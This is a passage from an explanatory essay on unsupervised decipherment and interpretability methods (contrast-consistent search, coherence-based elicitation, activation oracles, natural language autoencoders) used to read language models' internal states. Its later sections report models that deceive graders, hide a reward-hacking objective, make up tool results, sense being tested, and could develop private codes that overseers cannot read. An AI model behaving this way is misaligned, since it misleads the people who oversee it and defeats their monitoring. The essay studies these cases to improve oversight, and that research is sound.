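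DuoJEPA is still relevant to the hypothesis of a shared geometry, because a single rotation with a change of scale accounted for most of the translation between its two spaces. But in a comparison without the translation objective, a rotation related the two spaces much less closely. The researchers conclude that joint training probably produced this relation rather than revealing one that would have developed anyway.

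They also report a theorem by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun about networks of this type. If each network learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, two networks trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Paired samples identify this rotation. A method without pairs has to use finer details of the data than averages and variances, such as Dar's clusters, and works only if those details are lopsided enough.

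### Languages invented by artificial agents

Two embedding models trained on human text might be expected to resemble each other, but Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate languages that no person had written. In their game, one network receives a photograph and sends a message of six symbols from a set of 64. A second network uses the message to pick the photograph out of ten. Trained pairs chose correctly 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were, compared with 14% for untrained networks.

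The researchers then gave a translation program the recorded messages and a separate collection of English captions, without showing it which caption went with which message. The program already had a model of English. It learned partly by translating in one direction and back, much as vec2vec does.

The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with reference texts, here five human captions of each photograph. Translations of messages from trained networks scored between 6.08 and 9.21, and those from untrained networks scored 0.071. The same method scored 5.65 on real Chinese captions, though it had far fewer captions than messages to learn from. The translations usually named the main objects in a photograph but got details wrong, and one added "and a mouse" to a scene without one.

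Because the program has learned to write captions, it might score a few points with sentences that suit many photographs. The untrained networks do not fully control for this, because the program's output for them was so poor. Comparing each translation with the captions of a different photograph would show how much of the score depends on the message.

The invented languages also had much in common with English from the start. The captions described the same collection of photographs that the networks saw, and the networks' image-processing components had been pretrained on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into human categories. Networks trained without such categories might develop languages that are harder to translate. Even with the shared photographs and this pretraining, the program's successes on one invented language did not predict those on another, so each pair of networks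 seems to have developed its own way of describing the photographs.

### Arm movements from brain recordings

In brain research, the second code can be arm movement instead of language. A conventional movement decoder learns from simultaneous recordings of neural activity and arm movement. Dyer, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2016), in *A cryptography-based approach for movement decoding*, did not use this pairing. They looked for a transformation of the neural data that made its overall distribution resemble that of typical arm movements. The abstract for a University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute talk, *Neural Cryptography*, compares this to looking for the key that makes a ciphertext most resemble a known language.

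According to Penn Engineering, the data came from three rhesus macaques that reached for targets around a central starting point while electrodes recorded several hundred neurons associated with arm movement. Such a task can easily be symmetrical. If the monkeys reached equally often and in the same way in every direction, the movements would form a regular pattern around the centre, and a rotated copy of that pattern would fit as well as the true solution. The method can work only if the movements are uneven, for example because some targets are more common than others.

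### What theory guarantees

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when a method like this must succeed. They were thinking of sperm whales, but their main example uses Welsh:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

The reader also has four English sentences: *sharks eat salmon*, *salmon eat herring*, *sharks eat sharks* and *herring eat mysidacea* (a group of small crustaceans). *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only word that occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, as *sharks* is in English, so it probably means "sharks". *Eog* is the only other animal that occurs with *siarc*, so it must be salmon, which makes *bennog* herring.

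Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, we would know from the Welsh text only that one animal eats a second, which eats a third. Even if we assume that the eater is named first, *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog* could be sharks, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and crustaceans.

In the general version, each language is a network of facts about which things are related. The program chooses the translation that makes the source sentences most plausible in the target language. With high probability, its error rate is at most of the order of

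log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

Here, n is the number of things in the target language, r is the number in the source language, d is the average number of relations per thing, and m is the number of source sentences. The parameter α measures how far the two languages agree about the facts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

More text reduces only the second term. The first term remains even with unlimited text, because some parts of the network may be interchangeable, like the corners of a square. The first term shrinks when the languages agree more or when each thing has more relations. A richer language is easier to translate because a word with many relations has fewer possible counterparts.

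Their second model makes no assumption about linguistic structure. It supposes that a fraction α of possible texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose that a translator gets a share ε of texts wrong. Each text then has a chance of about αε of coming out as nonsense, so the translator gets through m texts without producing any with a probability of about e^(−αεm). If there are K possible translators, about K × e^(−αεm) bad ones remain. This number falls to one when

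ε = ln K / (αm).

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound of this form, up to a constant factor. It resembles Shannon's unicity distance, with ln K as the size of the key and α in place of the redundancy. The bound also requires the source language to have enough different texts, since repeats of the same few calls add no information.

Both results assume that the correct translator is among those considered and that the program has a good model of which translations are plausible. Like Shannon's formula, they also assume unlimited computing time. The researchers tested the theorems only on artificial data. In the network model, the source language described about nine things and the target language ten.

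Speech recognition is a more realistic case, with recordings as one code and written text as the other. Unpaired recordings and text do not generally determine which sounds go with which letters. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof from *A Theory of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Wang, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2023) that the correspondence is unique if the syllable boundaries are known and the language meets some mild conditions. The proof also requires the text to have the same statistics as the speech.

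This last requirement makes a large difference. On English audiobooks, the 2026 system got 21.8% of characters wrong when its text consisted of transcripts of the same recordings, with the pairing removed, and 35.9% wrong when the text came from elsewhere.

### One side has to be readable

A program that matched the unlabelled features of two networks would produce a list of pairs, such as feature 812 in one network and feature 4,031 in the other. The list might show that both networks make the same distinction, but not what the distinction is. A perfect match between two unread scripts would also leave the meaning of their signs unknown.

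In each experiment that produced a useful translation, one of the two codes was already readable. Levy and colleagues had English captions, and Dyer and colleagues knew how monkeys move their arms. Jha and colleagues could recognise the topic of a tweet because they could run the word for that topic through the known model and find its position. The readable code served the same purpose as Hebrew in the decipherment of Ugaritic. Any mistakes in reading it carry over to the other code, so a wrong label for a feature in one network would become a wrong label for the matching feature in the other.

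A plausible result can also be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

Even a correct match covers only what the two codes have in common. Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation from whale to English by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both. When the whales discuss what they perceive with their sonar, she may be able to write only "(something about echolocation)".

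## Can a rule of logic stand in for the key?

Matching two codes requires a second code that somebody can already read. A rule of logic might serve the same purpose with less prior knowledge. Friberg could work out the values of Proto-Elamite digits because sums have to add up, and truth also follows rules, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If a language model's activations represent which statements are true, a researcher might find that representation by looking for something that follows this rule, without knowing whether any of the statements are true.

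Such a method would be most useful for questions that people can't answer reliably. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a popular misconception even when its activations contain the information needed for the right answer. For questions beyond human ability, nobody can supply the correct labels to train a detector.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

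1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the network and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability. It gives p(yes), the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p(no), the probability that the "No" version is true.

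Training adjusts the weights to make the average of this loss over all the questions as small as possible:

loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Here are four possible results for the question about cats.

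| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. A probe that swaps true and false, by replacing every probability p with 1 − p, follows the rule just as well as the original. This is relabelling ambiguity with only two values to exchange.

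The swap leaves the loss from this formula unchanged only when the two probabilities add up to exactly 1. With 0.9 and 0.2 the loss is 0.05, and after the swap, with 0.1 and 0.8, it is 0.02. The difference arises because the second term lowers the loss for probabilities near 0 but not for those near 1, which has nothing to do with truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by including 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no) in the minimum, so that the swap never changes the loss.

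Naming the two sides therefore takes at least one outside fact, and one question with a known answer is enough if the probe is otherwise reliable. Burns and colleagues scored the probe under each way of naming the sides and kept the better result, so they used the correct answers for this one choice.

They also proposed a way to name the sides without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements on opposite sides. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever side the probe puts it on must be the false side. This works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements. It also requires an outside fact, namely which word means "and", because the laws of logic would still hold if we swapped "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" everywhere.

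### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of questions, on which guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the averages for five of the models and omits the sixth, which had been trained on most of the test material.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own answers, adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no" | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Direction in which the pairs differ most | 70.1% |
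| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

These models are now very old, but comparing the methods is still informative. CCS found something related to truth without labels, and a probe trained on one set of questions often worked on quite different ones. But the method in the third row does not use the rule. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. It did almost as well, so most of CCS's success probably came from comparing two texts that differ in little except the answer.

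Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. That is encouraging, but Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, pointed out that the other five models showed no significant drop, so there was little effect for CCS to resist. Burns and colleagues also found that putting correct answers there had a similar effect, so the falsehoods may not have caused the drop.

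### Other properties that follow the rule

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-no property of a question can satisfy the rule as well as truth does. For example, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, which is a perfect score.

They also proved that reversing a probe's answers to any selection of questions leaves its score under the corrected loss unchanged. For 100 questions, 2^100 sets of answers fit equally well, so the rule by itself gives no information about the answer to any question. If the only possible change were swapping true and false throughout, one known answer would be enough to identify the right set, but because any selection can be reversed, it takes all 100.

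In practice, the choice is much narrower because the probe must be a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The proofs do not show that such a probe could express any property you like, or that training would find it. CCS might still work if truth were the easiest suitable property to find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it was.

In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each text. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and in many of the 50 training runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would have broken the rule, because the word was the same in both versions of a pair. The probe must have used a combination,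 such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative".

Real data rarely contain anything so odd, so the researchers next added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This result is less surprising because the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The researchers add that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

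A subtler version never stated Alice's opinion about the text. The task was to name the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Nearly half of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, matched her wrong answers about companies but did relatively well on other topics. Such a probe could easily pass a spot check. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave correct answers here, and a model trained to follow instructions was not affected.

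Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few properties behave like truth, which would let researchers list them and pick the right one. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Many of these sets of beliefs are consistent, so adding more rules of logic would not exclude them.

### Adding assumptions

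Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They grouped similar pairs of activations and subtracted each group's average. If the "Banana" pairs form one group and the "Shed" pairs another, this should remove most of the difference between them. The method assumes the groups reflect the distraction and not the truth, and a researcher without labels can't check that assumption directly.

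Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, made a larger change. Their method, internal coherence maximization, does not look for a direction in the activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole collection of statements, with the highest value of

score = α × Σ log P(label | its statement, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions.

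The probabilities come from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The first part of the score is high if the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, but fewer as the search goes on.

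Wen and colleagues give an example with two claims and their reversals. The claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Logic requires only that each claim and its reversal have different labels, which leaves four possibilities. In two of them, the honesty and code claims get opposite labels, so one label is a poor guide to the other. In the other two, both claims are labelled true or both are labelled false. The model is more likely to label both true because it learned from human text how people use the word "harmless".

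The word "harmless" and the model's training therefore determine which side gets which label, and logic plays a smaller part. With the check for contradictions removed, results on one task got only moderately worse. On another, the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

The table compares the method with CCS and with training on labels.

| Task | CCS | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on labels |
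|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Each label in the last row came from a single human judgement, while the labels in the other rows were the benchmarks' correct answers. The comparison with CCS is uneven because CCS trained only a small probe, while the methods in the other two columns trained the language model further. Matching correct labels is still impressive.

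Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then used the method to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training connected good poems with mentioning the sun. The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically why methods like this work. Among methods that prefer labels that are easy to predict together, the one with the best guaranteed accuracy uses the probabilities closest to those of the process that produced the correct answers. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process. In their view, the search uses no labels, but the procedure as a whole is supervised through the model's pretraining.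 The pretrained model has the same role as the statistics of Spanish in Knight and Yamada's decipherment program.

### Harder tests

Some of the success came from easy tests. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the consistency check for common misconceptions may have leaked answers. The program treated two answers to a question as consistent only if giving them the same label agreed with the benchmark. If all the answers to a question were false, the program had to label them all true or all false, so one obviously false answer revealed that the others were false too. On the other tasks, much simpler methods came close to the original results. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones.

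They also had trouble reproducing the search. On the task of choosing the better reply, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without correct labels would not know when to stop the search.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for CCS and several other methods, including a relative of Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual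 accuracy.

Another test was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No method that learned from these unbalanced examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-weight model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. A few labels from an easy subject can therefore work better than a large unlabelled collection from the subject being tested, but the method assumes that the model represents truth the same way in both.

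Most methods were also about as confident in political value judgements as in arithmetic. Combining several methods, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most about silent failures, since people would use these methods where they have no answers to check them against.

### Which labels, and for what?

If truth always coincides with some other property in the labelled easy cases, a probe can learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With the ally, the true bit and the required answer are identical. Two probes trained on slightly different prompts both had perfect accuracy with the ally. With the rival, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit, but the other had 0.080, ranking the cases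 almost perfectly backwards because it was tracking the required answer.

Labelled cases where the two properties differ can separate them. Training the probe on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit, although this also gave the probe more data. For questions beyond human ability, the equivalent would be cases where the truth differs from what people believe, and people can't label those.

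Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use pairs of prompts for the more modest purpose of adjusting a probe trained with labels. They keep the question and proposed answer the same but change the instructions, for instance from "Yes or No" to "A or B". The differences between the activations should then reflect how the model has to express its judgement. Jang and colleagues find the main directions of these differences without labels and remove them from the probe.

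The probe had an AUROC of 0.815 when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct, but only 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was incorrect. Removing those directions raised the 0.650 to 0.802, although the researchers had not used that wording to find them. The method also worked on a model they added later, with predictions made in advance. It assumes that changing the instructions doesn't change the model's judgement. The results were similar when the researchers used only pairs in which the model had expressed the same judgement both times.

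The labels still determine what the probe measures. Jang and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's ordinary answers instead of the correct ones. That probe could recover those answers, including the wrong ones, under changed instructions.

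## Can a model be trained to put activations into words?

A CCS probe gives one probability for each statement, and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of features that someone still has to label. Researchers can also train a language model to take an activation as input and write about it in English. The training has to include some check on accuracy, or the model may write whatever sounds right. In one design, researchers train the model on questions whose answers they know from the source text. In the other, a second model has to rebuild the activation from the first model's description.

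### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the question-answering design, called LatentQA, in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe its training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes an instruction that gives the target network a trait or goal, along with a question about that trait or goal and the answer. The researchers run the network on the instruction, record its activations, and train a second model to answer the question from those activations. For example, if the instruction was to talk like a pirate, the researchers know the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone.

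Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models of this kind on more varied questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the target network with extra training. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation and a question. At each placeholder, the program adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

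h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The roughly one million training examples included yes-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and LatentQA's questions about instructions. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Any text supplies the answers to this task, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

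They then tested the oracles on information that the text did not contain. One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, it named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, a method that ignored the activations did better than the oracle, by having the model complete a user's sentence that began with words such as "The secret is".

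An oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the source text and answering from that, which would show little about how the network interpreted the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained networks on facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. When asked for facts such as that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and untrained copies of those oracles about 5%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The networks answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the networks could report. But the activations for a name may not contain all those facts. In a similar earlier test, probes trained on the correct answers were right only 25% of the time.

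*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the same problem of reconstructed text as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It also reports faults in both the LatentQA data and the task of predicting nearby tokens. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model failed completely.

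Oracles also make up answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs often guessed wrongly, partly because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the network represents the user as Russian could say yes because that sounds likely.

### Describing and rebuilding

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use questions. One copy of the target network, the describer, turns an activation into text, and a second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

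1. **Record activations.** Run text through the target network and record its activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. **Prepare both copies.** Have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that stop at a random point and list what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. Train the describer to produce these summaries from the activations at the stopping points, and train the reconstructor to do the reverse.
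3. **Describe.** Give the describer a new activation h in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
4. **Rebuild.** Give the reconstructor only z. It outputs a rebuilt activation ĥ.
5. **Adjust.** Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and reward the describer for descriptions that lead to a small error. A penalty discourages the describer from moving far from the style it learned in step 2.

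Steps 3 to 5 then repeat for many more activations. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here, h̄ is the average activation. If always predicting h̄ gave an average error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations had an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Preparation alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

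Steps 3 to 5 use no labels, and on their own they would not resolve the relabelling ambiguity. If the describer wrote "cat" for every text about dogs and "dog" for every text about cats, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstruction error could be just as low. This is the same problem as in the vec2vec example, where the model could swap recipes and court rulings without increasing the round-trip error.

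Both copies already know English, which helps anchor the words to their usual meanings. The reconstructor begins as the first part of the target network, which already turns the word "dog" into activations connected with dogs, so the swap would take extra learning. Claude's summaries in step 2 are a second anchor. They are effectively labels, although they describe the text and offer only guesses about what the network does with it.

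### Findings absent from the output

The descriptions have sometimes led researchers to facts they could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied in Russian, and even before the first plausible clue in the prompt, a mention of vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each involving a different language. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the training data. These examples are good evidence because, like the tripod tablet from Pylos, they were not used to produce the reading.

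In a training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions of its activations did, and they presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. Here the researchers had no training data to check this interpretation against.

They then looked more systematically for unspoken awareness of being tested. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random points in Opus 4.6's replies and counted the conversation as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of conversations counted as aware. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its written output. Because one description out of 50 is enough, the measure is sensitive to false alarms. If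 one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, about 5% of conversations would be flagged. In a comparison set of 50 ordinary coding conversations, it flagged two, both about designing tests.

The measure fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as we would expect if it reflects suspicion of a test. But it missed some cases of awareness. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the model's written replies showed awareness more often than the descriptions did, probably because the 50 points rarely fell near the relevant words.

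Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But they argue that this state may represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. The comparisons would give the same results in either case.

Another experiment used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its replies, and to hide that it did so. Its training text included an invented Oxford paper about 52 such flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations, some of which named the Oxford study, found the cause without access to the training data.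 Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible.

However, the describer in this experiment started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights contained the same information about the invented paper. An activation related to the paper's subject may have led the describer to mention it, even if the activation did not represent the paper itself. An auditor can use the clue either way, but it is weaker evidence of what that activation represented.

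### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

A reconstructor needs only enough information to tell one activation from another. Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing them.

The two models could therefore develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. This happened in early experiments without the preparation in step 2, where some describers began to produce garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

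Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes by rewriting the finished descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Changing the words or their order should destroy any information hidden in them. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, reduced the FVE much more, but this result is harder to interpret because both changes also remove ordinary information.

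These results make a code based on wording unlikely, but they don't exclude one based on false content. In the cats and dogs example, the French translation would say *chat* where the English said "cat", and the reconstructor could still swap the animals back.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an online report of research from summer 2026, shows that false content can work nearly as well as true content. The researchers trained two describer–reconstructor pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude wrote the usual step 2 summaries for one pair, and was told to make every statement false for the other. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the describers' claims were true of the source text, with partial credit.

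| Summaries in step 2 | FVE after step 2 | Final FVE | True claims after step 2 | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start is in effect a language-swap control. The two describers are almost impossible to tell apart by reconstruction alone, just as a Kurdish reading of the Spanish cipher scored nearly as well as a Portuguese one. Training corrected the false describer only slightly and made the normal one less truthful.

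A few true words may have been enough for the reconstructor. Even when Claude invented everything else, it usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which covers the end of the text, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements could also have been informative if they varied with the subject in a regular way.

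Training removed content that didn't help with reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions after fewer than 100 of about 780 training rounds. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that are the same for every activation waste space. A falsehood that changes with the activation can survive because it helps identify the activation.

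The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. The describer for Opus 4.6 did better on the same kind of question. Its claims were true 64% of the time for the theme of a text, 28% for particular people or things, and 24% for details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either small pair's, which is another sign that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more accurate descriptions.

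Many of the false claims are close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not name. The describer seems to have identified the subject and added details that usually accompany it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify a single claim. In practice, they read descriptions for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

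All these percentages are for claims about the source text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter most to a safety researcher are about the network's plans or suspicions, which can't be checked this way. The describer may be more or less accurate on those than on claims about the text.

### Tests of hidden information

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for questions about a network's internal information that have known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to work out the age group of a blogger, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of an essay writer. They gave it either the text or only descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

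The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen did not report when it read the text. The describer, a separately trained copy of Qwen, may have inferred some of it itself, since the clues were in the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen.

They also tested whether a description could reveal the cause of a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen answered that one wrongly, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. A language model then had to judge from a description alone whether the square was the cause. Its accuracy rose early in the describer's training and then stopped improving, whatever changes the researchers made to the method. They suggest that an activation may contain little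 information about what the network would have done with a different prompt. They also cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of changing the prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the network represented the result as false. But scores on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare versions of the method.

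All the test scores rose in the first 100 rounds of training, but those for book periods and the steps of mental arithmetic later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. The describer may have learned to use its limited space for quotations from the text, which help reconstruction but are of little use to an auditor. Rewarding true claims for 50 rounds at the end made the checkable claims more accurate, but using that reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

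### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms (*Interpretability team priorities update*). It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less.

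Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates unwanted behaviour after the fact, including cyber exploits against real systems, and these investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. On the evidence above, written descriptions of activations are better suited to such investigations than to triggering automatic alarms. Descriptions that get the theme right two times in three can help an investigator decide where to look, but an alarm based on one detail would often be false, and the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

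The computation required is another limit. A describer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This helped detect made-up results that ran over many tokens, but made secret words harder to find because the word usually showed up at only one point.

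### English as the known language

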